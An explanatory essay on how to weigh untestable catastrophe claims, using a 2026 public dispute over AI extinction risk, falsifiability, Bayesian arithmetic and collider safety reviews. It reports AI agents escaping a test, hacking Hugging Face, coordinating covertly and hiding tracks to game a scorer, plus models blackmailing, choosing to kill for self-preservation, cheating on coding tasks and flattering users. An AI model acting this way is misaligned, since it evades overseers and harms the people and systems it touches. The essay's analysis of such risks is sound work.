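# Speculative catastrophe risks that cannot be tested: how much weight they deserve and how to argue about them in public

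## What an untestable catastrophe claim is

A speculative risk is a possible harm that people infer from theory, analogy or scenarios, with no recorded instance of the harm itself. Some speculative risks are also existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Warnings about these risks are hard to check. Engineers learn from bridges that collapse, and doctors learn from patients who have taken a drug, but no one would be left to learn from human extinction. Governments and voters have to judge the warnings beforehand, using indirect evidence.

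Most recent writing on the subject is about extinction by artificial intelligence, an argument that moved from specialist forums to the evening news in the autumn of 2026.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, according to AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that can outthink the smartest humans, and nobody has built it yet. He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the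 decade is over. Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He replied the next day that he and his colleagues did believe this, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the same post, he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the post at length. People in the field use the nickname p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

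Two qualifications got less attention than the number. Hubinger was giving his own view, not Anthropic's, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted, and he rated the risk from existing models as low. Coxon likewise told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both warnings are about machines that do not exist, which is mainly why they are hard to check.

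Other insiders backed the two men. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that the more senior employees at AI companies were generally more worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to an essay in Prospect. Critics responded just as quickly. The newsletter Big Technology called the percentages guesswork and, for now, science fiction. A Pentagon official spoke of a doom loop. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blamed a "doomsday cult" in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an October interview.

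The dispute continued through November. On 16 September a coalition of consumer, civic and AI safety groups asked the US Senate for binding safety standards, in a letter on the website of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). On 19 November, as Anthropic's shares traded for the first time, Coxon spoke to protesters outside the company's headquarters. By the evening the market valued the company at about 1.27 trillion dollars. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and said he wanted a G20 agreement on this in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he was relying on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Trump had already taken the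 opposite position. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Three questions in one quarrel

Many of these people were answering different questions: whether the claim is credible, whether policymakers should act on it, and whether arguing about it in public does good or harm. An answer to one does not settle the others. The newsletter Big Technology, for example, treated the 10% figure as science fiction, but it also called it unwise to dismiss the fear completely, accepted that the researchers were sincere, and warned that a shouting match between "it will kill us all" and "it's marketing" was likely to produce terrible policy.

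Coxon's most repeated sentence is, strictly, a statement about what AI developers believe. Marks and Hubinger, who were well placed to know, confirmed it. The rival theory, that the whole thing was a publicity stunt, is also about what the speakers believe, and it looks weak. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* remarks that nobody clearly explained how an employee who attacks a company on his way out is doing its marketing. But sincere people can be wrong, so the developers' sincerity gives a listener only some reason to think that their belief is true.

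Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, took up the policy question. Appeals to the powers of an unfathomable superintelligence may do for casual conversation, he said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, but legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. That is a view about how good the evidence must be before a government acts. Somebody could hold it while privately thinking extinction quite likely. The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked for much less: it described the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", and wanted mandatory standards and independent audits on that footing. (It also cited the summer's incidents of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, so the word "plausibly" was not carrying the whole request.)

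In CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred to talk about what people can do rather than give probabilities. His reason was that the chance of disaster is very low if developers build the technology well and very high if they build it badly. On that view, there is no single probability for policymakers to wait for, because the risk depends on the policies they choose.

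Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in a passage quoted by Prospect that building regulations around a "future fantasy" means giving up on governing the technology we already have. He worries about how public talk of catastrophe affects regulation, but by choosing the word "fantasy" he also treats the risk as not credible. Coxon, by contrast, complained that the public hears too little because executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and admit to fear in private.

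### What Popper's criterion was for

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raised the most philosophical objection. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that one must be able to prove or disprove them, so that they do not become like religious arguments. Sankar similarly contrasted a scientific critique of AI with a "theological" one.

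The criterion comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *Logik der Forschung* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He wanted to distinguish science from non-science. Einstein's theory of gravity qualified because it implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a definite amount. If astronomers had found no bending when they photographed the eclipse of 1919, the result would have counted strongly against the theory. Popper thought that no observation could contradict the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory in this way. He once described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit it, and Adler immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority, without having seen the child.

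One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. One sighting would prove "somewhere there is a black swan", but no search can refute it, because the bird may be somewhere nobody has looked. Anyone who demands that we "prove or disprove" a claim is therefore asking for more than Popper did. He thought that nobody can prove a general theory, and required only that evidence could refute it.

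He also did not use the criterion to sort true claims from false ones. The horoscope prediction that you will break a leg on Thursday is falsifiable and almost certainly false. The ancient idea that matter consists of atoms was true, though for two thousand years nobody knew how to test it. If Khlaaf is right that the extinction claim is unfalsifiable, then it is not a scientific claim in Popper's sense, and those who make it should not present it with the authority of science. That leaves open whether the claim is true and whether anyone can safely ignore it.

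### Unfalsifiable, or untestable in time

People use "untestable" for two kinds of claim. Some are unfalsifiable in principle, meaning they are compatible with every possible observation. Others are untestable in practice, meaning some observation could refute them, but nobody can make such an observation before the decision is due. A warning of extinction can fall into either category depending on its wording.

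No number of safe years can refute the claim that "AI will kill everyone some day", just as no number of lakes without black swans can refute the claim that there is one on some other lake. The claim that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036 is falsifiable, because anyone alive in 2037 could refute it. But a senator voting in 2026 doesn't have that evidence, and if the claim were true, nobody would be left to record it. The conditional claim that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence can also be tested directly, by building one.

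The sceptic's claim that AI will never kill everyone has the same problem, because the one event that would refute it would leave nobody alive to know it was wrong.

Khlaaf's charge is strongest against one reply to doubters who point out physical obstacles. Xing says that assembling a lethal virus depends on exact sequence, temperature and order, so most attempts would fail, and Khlaaf notes that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, replies that such details don't matter, because a sufficiently capable AI would find methods that no human has imagined. If he may give that answer to every obstacle, then no fact about laboratories or missile silos can count for or against him. The whole claim is still not irrefutable, because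 it depends on the premise that AI systems will start to improve themselves without human help and will become that capable, and people can at least watch whether this is happening.

Some people who warn of catastrophe also make shorter-term predictions. Coxon told the BBC that he expects a very large number of hacking incidents next year, according to Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca*. Anyone can check that prediction, but many people who think the extinction talk is nonsense expect the same thing.

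People have made similar arguments about subjects other than AI. Before the particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN started up, critics feared that a collision might create a tiny black hole or an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described self-replicating nanomachines that might, if they escaped, turn the living world into copies of themselves. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, so they might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Asteroids differ from these examples because past impacts have left craters, from which astronomers can estimate how often a large one strikes.

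### Terms for weighing a claim

The rest of the vocabulary is easier to grasp on a smaller catastrophe. A couple are planning a garden wedding in June.

Their *prior* is the probability they give to rain before considering a particular piece of evidence. If it rains on one June day in ten where they live, their prior is 10%. June days in their town are the *reference class*, the set of past cases they use to estimate how likely a new event is. That morning they see dark clouds. Suppose such clouds appear on 80% of mornings that turn wet and 20% of those that stay dry. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable an observation is if one claim is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival claim is true. Here it is 80 divided by 20, or 4. By Bayes' rule, the couple multiply their starting odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, a chance of about 31%. *Evidential weight* is how much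 a consideration should change a reasonable person's confidence. The clouds have a fair amount, while an uncle's bad knee has none because it aches as often in dry weather as in wet.

The same calculation applies to p(doom). Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at practically zero, and humanity survives to 2036. The first person gave survival a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it about 1, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9. An onlooker who began with even odds between the two would now favour the sceptic by 53 to 47, a shift of three percentage points after ten years. A 10% probability is compatible with either outcome, so survival cannot falsify it, but survival is still slight evidence against it. The word "falsifiable" tends to obscure the fact that evidence comes in degrees.

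A 31% chance of rain is enough reason to hire a tent for the garden wedding, but not to cancel it. A *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before a decision may rest on it, and the couple apply a different standard to each decision. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if neither proves its case. If a tent pole comes back broken and nobody can show who broke it, the hire contract determines who pays. Xing puts the burden on whoever wants a new law. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. That statement is nearly decisive for a reader who puts the burden on the developers, but it need not be for Xing, even if the two agree on every fact about the technology.

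Finally, *agenda setting* is influence over which issues people and institutions attend to, as distinct from what they conclude. An aunt who brings up rain at every family dinner may persuade nobody that it will rain, but the family still spends the evening discussing tents. If they then forget to ring the caterer, that illustrates the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that talk of speculative catastrophe reduces attention to present harms. The essay in Prospect mainly complains that the AI industry has set the terms of debate, and it objects to that framing more than to the probabilities. Burnham told the committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office in July. His remark is decent evidence that the subject rose up the agenda, but no evidence that present harms lost attention as a result. A prime minister can attend to both, and in the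 same hearing he also discussed a cyberattack that had knocked out welfare services the week before.

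## Finding out what the claim predicts

A policymaker who cannot test a prediction of the end of the world can still check the things that would have to happen first. People who issue such warnings and people who dismiss them often leave these out. To identify them, she can split the claim into stages and, for each stage, find a competing account that someone actually holds. She can then write down what each side expects to see and by what date. It helps to do all this before looking at the evidence, and to keep the written record.

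Astronomers routinely test long-range forecasts by checking what they predict in the near term. Suppose an astronomer announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in six years. The orbit she calculated also gives the asteroid's position next Tuesday, and a colleague's orbit gives a slightly different one. They can learn whose orbit is better by observing the asteroid on Tuesday night, without waiting six years.

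Finding out what the claim about AI predicts takes more work. The argument most people have in mind comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), the 2025 book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *IABIED Book Review* breaks the book's case into parts: intelligence is powerful enough to transform or destroy the world; people will probably build a superintelligence this century; aligning it with human values will be extremely difficult; and by default its own values would be strange. Before anyone dies, the machine must also act on those values and win against humans.

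Some of these stages are much easier to test than others. The first rests on what humans have done with their intelligence, and few people dispute it. The second can be checked against a date if the speaker gives one, as Coxon did when he named the end of the decade. The third concerns what training does to an AI model. Developers keep training new models, so anyone can ask each side to predict what the next ones will do. Only the last stage offers nothing to observe in advance.

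For the third stage, a rival account is easy to find. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes today's AI systems as really nice and somewhat naive. It says that as developers apply more training pressure, the models get cleverer and better at doing what the developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training produces drives nobody chose, so the two accounts differ about next year's models. "The warning is wrong" would not have served as a rival, because it implies nothing about them.

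### Premises nobody wrote down

An argument is hard to split into stages when its author has left some of them out. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for these missing stages. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit left 81, and at least two of the three authors read each one.

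Many of the writers move from discussing AI to discussing "artificial general intelligence" without defining it or saying how to tell when it has arrived. A considerable share bring in machine consciousness or sentience, often treating it as just a matter of time. Almost none mention the chips, server farms, investment and politics on which further progress depends. The papers are also unclear about what to look out for, which is the most serious problem for anyone trying to extract predictions from them. Some tie the arrival of advanced AI to a brilliant idea that nobody can foresee, so a worried government would have no warning signs to monitor.

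Bareis and colleagues turn these findings into a list of questions for readers. What would prove that somebody had built a general intelligence, or that humans had lost control of it? Does the author assume that growth is linear or exponential? Does the author gain from the attention? These are good questions, and a fair number of sceptics would struggle with most of them too. But the review is weaker evidence than "81 papers" suggests. Bareis and colleagues mostly report their findings as "many papers" or "almost no contribution", without counts. They covered only indexed journals, although they say that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and they searched about a year before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out.

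They conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries" more than plausible trajectories. That goes further than their evidence, because a premise that an author leaves out may still be true. If a paper on superintelligence never mentions chips, its author is assuming that the supply will hold up. Readers can check this by writing the assumption down as another stage and looking at the chip industry. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions in the collection, does something like this from the sceptical side. He argues that hardware growth is slowing and that research is becoming less productive, and people can measure both.

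In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), a management scholar at the University of Tunis, compared each step of the argument with the record of 2023 to 2025. He recorded "none observed" for both runaway self-improvement and misaligned superintelligence. He also derived a prediction from the claim he was criticizing, which most critics don't do. If AI were improving itself, he reasoned, each gain should require less human effort and less computing power. Instead, annual research spending rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

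The exam has a maximum score, so gains have to shrink as models approach it, whoever is right about self-improvement. His chart of smooth progress was also a test that the warning could hardly have passed, because he calculated the curve from the growth in computing power, using a formula that converts computing power into performance. Improvements that came from better design could not have appeared in it.

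Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also weaker evidence against the idea than it may seem. I. J. Good, who proposed the idea in 1965, was writing about a machine that designs machines better than human engineers do. Nobody had such a machine in November 2025, so believers and sceptics would both expect no explosion by then.

### The case against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) focus on the demand for earlier predictions. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by remarking that their critics say their work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. They accept that it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists, but they want a theory with some support from systems that people can examine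 now. If Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of training makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". In the chapter that should have presented the evidence, they found a fictional dialogue, some vignettes about an invented company and effectively no empirical research.

Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat new evidence. The two were writing about alignment long before language models appeared, but according to the critics, they neither foresaw such models nor predicted that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly. When the models arrived, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had been compatible with them all along. They may have reinterpreted their old claims, or the claims may always have been vague enough to fit anything. Either way, the critics say, they explain data afterwards without ever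 committing to predictions beforehand, which is one reason the essay compares their method with theology.

The nearest thing to empirical support that Barnett and colleagues could find was a list of six cases in the book's online supplement:

- Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading malicious code and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
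- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, flattering its users whatever they wrote.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that every one of them is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI systems every day without catching them plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict".

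That last remark is in tension with the main charge. If the theory predicts plotting by today's chatbots, then it is falsifiable, and the evidence so far counts against it. The most charitable reading of the two complaints together is that the natural version of the theory has failed and Yudkowsky and Soares have withdrawn to one that cannot be falsified. Whether they did depends on what they wrote before language models existed. Without a dated list of predictions from that time, each side can give its own account of whether the theory changed.

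The underlying disagreement is about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with evolution, which produced results nobody could have predicted, such as peacocks' tails and the human taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could work only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts all of a model's internal numbers. They think training is more like upbringing instead. A child who grows up where everybody thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

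A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected that developers only write a fairly simple rule for scoring a model's output, and an automatic procedure then sets the model's internal numbers. The reader compared this to the way DNA might specify a brain that then learns for itself. Neither this comparison nor the essay's settles much, but if developers do have fine control, unwanted behaviour should become rarer with each generation of models. Barnett and colleagues say that this happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released models, noticed problems and patched them.

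### What the book's defenders answer

The six cases come from *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares grant there that modern AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. But they argue that a machine that deeply wants to help would behave this way, and so would one with odd drives that happen to coincide with helping under ordinary conditions. They therefore look at edge cases to distinguish the two, and find the results worrying. This partly meets the demand for predictions about present systems, because it identifies a rival theory and where the two theories' predictions should differ.

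Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. A person could have many motives for sharing food, but without specific evidence nobody should take murder seriously as one of them. The comparison works because people have long experience of coworkers and cookies, so the prior probability of poisoning is tiny. Nobody has comparable experience of artificial minds, so the right starting prior is much less clear.

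Another page of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, is relevant to the complaint that the bad behaviour looks human. Language models switch between personas. ChatGPT will explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage such delusions itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think the mechanism that selects the persona is what matters, and that a human-looking persona reveals little about it.

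That reply is coherent, but if the theory of alien drives fits both human-looking and inhuman-looking misbehaviour, the six cases cannot support alien drives over human ones. They do support both over the theory that AI is easy to make nice.

The "human drives" theory can be made to fit almost any behaviour just as easily. People have done nearly everything, so it is hard to think of a misbehaviour that would not count as human. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer one candidate, the very strange behaviour of models given exotic inputs designed to trip them up. Barnett and colleagues set this aside, arguing that there is no reason to expect future superintelligences to face such inputs. They may be right, but they are explaining an awkward observation after the fact, which is what they accuse the other side of doing.

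It is also unclear how much the extinction argument depends on AI drives being alien. Another reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay called this a red herring. He wrote that if one human became superintelligent, the risk of disaster would also be high, because that person would have preferences that other people don't share. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful but makes a similar concession. It says that even minor flaws in human-like motives would be a problem in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard, though it goes on to argue that developers can aim for systems that follow instructions instead. So even if the Mechanize founders are right about human drives, they would still have to answer most of the extinction argument.

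A third reply to Barnett and colleagues is that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so the argument for them must be logical rather than empirical. This is a good explanation of why evidence is missing, but it does not replace that evidence.

### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize authors, had already made this complaint in 2024, in response to MIRI's newly published communications strategy. He said MIRI's researchers rarely offered novel predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe. Several people there seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that anyone who understood the world well enough to justify that much confidence should also be able to predict something that would happen sooner.

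Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps in between. His defenders pointed out that a chess player cannot predict the moves of a strong computer program but can be sure of losing to it, and that scientists can describe the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Barnett objected that the chess example assumes there are only two players, with all the humans on one side and all the AIs on the other, and that it is clear what would count as winning. Someone else pointed out that a climate model for 2100 also produces figures for 2040 and 2070, and that scientists would distrust one that didn't. Endpoints can be easier to predict, but a person who understands why an endpoint is coming can usually say something about the steps leading to it.

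Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who regards his own views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, raised a subtler objection. He argued that one can only say that two theories make the same predictions, not that one of them is unfalsifiable by itself. If their predictions are the same, both theories are equally untested. Suppose MIRI and the optimists both expect AI to become steadily more capable until, on MIRI's view, it kills everyone. The optimists can't criticize MIRI's view as untested, because theirs is too. They can only say that they thought doom unlikely to begin with and have seen nothing to change their minds.

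He also thought that the critics had short memories. In his telling, MIRI forecast that general AI was coming and would kill everyone, and nearly everybody else denied both halves. As the evidence came in, they accepted the first half and then announced that the second was unfalsifiable. (Barnett, for his part, was careful to exempt Kokotajlo, who had published detailed forecasts for the next several years.)

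Another participant replied that falsifiability is not always mutual. One theory might imply that the sky is green, another that it is not green, and a third that it could be either. All three differ, but the sky's colour could refute only the first two. A theory is falsifiable if it forbids some observation, whichever rival it is compared with. Kokotajlo answered that real theories seldom forbid anything outright and only make some observations more probable than others.

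### Two theories and ten outcomes

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. Under Theory A, each has a probability of 0.1. Under Theory B, the seventh has a probability of 0.6 and the other nine share the remaining 0.4 equally, at about 0.044 each. Every outcome is possible under both theories, so no result can strictly falsify either.

If the seventh outcome occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6 to 1 in favour of B. If any other outcome occurs, it is 0.1 divided by 0.044, or 2.25 to 1 in favour of A. An onlooker who began with even odds would then give B a probability of 86% in the first case and 31% in the second. Because theory A gives every outcome the same probability, it loses a lot of support when B's bolder prediction is right and gains only a modest amount when that prediction is wrong.

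A theory C might also give the seventh outcome a probability of 0.6 and otherwise match B. The experiment can still count against A, but the ratio between B and C is 1 whatever happens. Someone who gave C a 1% or a 50% chance against B beforehand still gives it the same chance afterward. Kokotajlo is right about this case. When two theories make the same predictions, testing cannot move anybody from one to the other, and it refutes neither. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a commentary on the Mechanize essay, takes the same view of AI, that much of a person's estimate comes from their prior.

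Before the experiment, the onlooker with even odds should expect the seventh outcome with a probability of 0.35, halfway between 0.6 and 0.1. So she has a 35% chance of ending at 86% confidence in B and a 65% chance of ending at 31%. Weighted by those chances, her expected confidence is 50%, which is where she started. The same holds for any theories and any numbers, so nobody can honestly expect every possible result to strengthen a belief. In the 2024 exchange, somebody used this against MIRI, arguing that if events had made its researchers surer of doom, different events would have made them less sure, and they ought to be able to say which. A defender replied that people can also grow surer by thinking alone, as mathematicians do. That is true, but a mathematician's colleagues can check her reasoning because she can show them the proof.

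The arithmetic also shows why the predictions need to be written down beforehand. After the seventh outcome, a supporter of A may say that A predicted it all along. If others accept this, A's 0.1 becomes 0.6, and the six-to-one result against A disappears.

### Who predicted the Hugging Face incident?

In late July 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators released a report in August. According to The Nation, about 1,200 agents coordinated the break-in and the attempts to cover it up, using message boards they had built without permission. METR, one of the groups that investigated, judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own agents, and Meta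 disclosed one.

People interpreted it very differently. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Some sceptics concluded only that a person with bad intentions could direct a similar swarm at a government website or a water plant. The Nation complains that others dismissed it as marketing.

Before the incident, Benjamin Todd had warned in *Why AI won't do what we want by default* that agents trained to pursue long-term goals were likely to learn self-preservation, accumulate resources, and lie and cheat. The incident fits his prediction well, but it fits poorly with the claim in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that more training pressure just gives developers more obedient models.

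But Barnett and colleagues can claim some credit too. Eight months earlier, they had listed reward hacking, along with sycophancy, among the most plausible future risks from AI. Reward hacking means finding a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted, and breaking out of a test to study its scorer is at least closely related. Neither camp discovered reward hacking. A comment under Barnett and colleagues' essay cites a 1998 paper in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The mere fact that AI agents cheated on a test is therefore poor evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares against Mechanize, since both sides expected cheating.

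To calculate how strongly such an incident favors one camp over another, we would need the probability each camp gave it in advance. Suppose that on New Year's Day 2026 the book's supporters had put the chance of one in the coming year at 40%, the Mechanize founders at 25% and the believers in alignment by default at 4%. The incident would then favor the book over alignment by default by a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1, but over Mechanize by only 1.6 to 1. These numbers are invented, and each camp could now invent others that make its own view look better.

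The details probably support the warnings slightly. Most readers of the phrase "reward hacking" would not picture coordination on that scale, with attempts at concealment. The Mechanize founders had relied on how rarely anyone catches AI systems plotting, though they meant plots to kill everyone and this was a plot to break into a website. El Louadi had also listed "autonomous strategic awareness" among the things nobody had observed, and that claim now needs at least a qualification. All of this concerns the third stage, what training does to AI systems. The agents showed no superhuman intelligence, as The Nation notes, so their break-in is very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

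The next round could be better, because the two sides disagree about what happens now. Barnett and colleagues believe that companies make AI safer by noticing faults and patching them. If they are right, break-ins per thousand test runs should fall after the repairs of 2026 and stay down as the agents become more capable. A sustained rise would count against them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. They could still expect disaster later even if break-ins fall, in which case the fall would not distinguish between the two theories. If they do expect that, they should say so before the figures come in.

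Cotra also wrote that future swarms could cover their tracks better, so there may never be another warning this clear. If 2027 passes without break-ins, that is a sound reason to take less comfort from the quiet, but not to be alarmed by it. Anybody who became more worried in July 2026 because of a break-in has to become at least slightly less worried after a year without any, or else explain why another break-in would have been reassuring.

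## Weighing indirect evidence

Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid ten kilometres wide strikes the Earth, although none has done so in recorded history. The physicist Adrian Kent gives the usual figure, once in a hundred million years, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Few people object to that figure.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain how astronomers estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and larger ones are rarer in a regular pattern, so astronomers can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any observed. Separately, they use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

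The extrapolation is reasonable because the same laws of motion apply to rocks of every size, the supply of rocks barely changes from one century to the next, and asteroids don't react to forecasts.

For AI, the closest equivalent of a small impact is an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody knows what measure to plot such incidents against. An asteroid twice as wide carries about eight times the energy at the same speed, but no formula relates a break-in at a software company to the loss of human control. The rate of incidents may also change with every new model and every repair. We have no damage threshold either, because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be for people to lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some forecasters have tried to calculate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human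 brain. Even if that assumption is right, we still wouldn't know whether people would lose control of such an AI.

A reader of their essay added another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI risk has no such baseline, because the companies that build AI also work on making it controllable, if only so that customers will buy it.

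Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with rough and contested judgments. That is fair, but the engineers had more than rough judgments. They had seen smaller versions of the accident when earlier flights came back with damaged seals, and they had a good enough idea of what cold does to rubber to explain how a larger one would happen. People have seen some small accidents with AI too, but they are still arguing about the explanation.

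### Two things a collider might make

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that this was not credible. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek's attempt to calm people seems to have started the next scare, about strangelets.

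Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, "up" and "down". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many "strange" quarks. If such matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet with a negative charge might attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

Wilczek and three other physicists examined the danger for Brookhaven. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions that all had to hold:

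- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to matter.
- A collision between heavy nuclei can produce one.
- The stable form has a negative charge, since ordinary nuclei would repel a positive one.

Specialists thought each of these unlikely. The reviewers also looked for places where the same conditions had already occurred naturally. In a commentary on the case, two other physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, wrote that "unlikely", "however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough" when the whole planet is at stake.

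Cosmic rays are particles that cross space at very high speed, and some of them are heavy nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from them. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei hit iron on its surface about 60 billion times a second, at energies that match an older Brookhaven accelerator. That adds up to roughly 10^28 collisions over the Moon's lifetime, whereas RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 in ten years. None of the lunar collisions has turned the Moon into strange matter.

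CERN's physicists later used the same argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which opponents also tried to stop in court. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10^22 times, which is about as many collisions as a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes would produce.

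### Why the Earth's survival was not enough

When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, whatever the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the product may hardly move at all. Similarly, when a lorry hits a parked car, the wreckage slides down the road, but when two identical lorries collide head-on, it stays where it is. A black hole from a cosmic ray might therefore fly straight through the Earth, while one from the LHC might fall in and stay.

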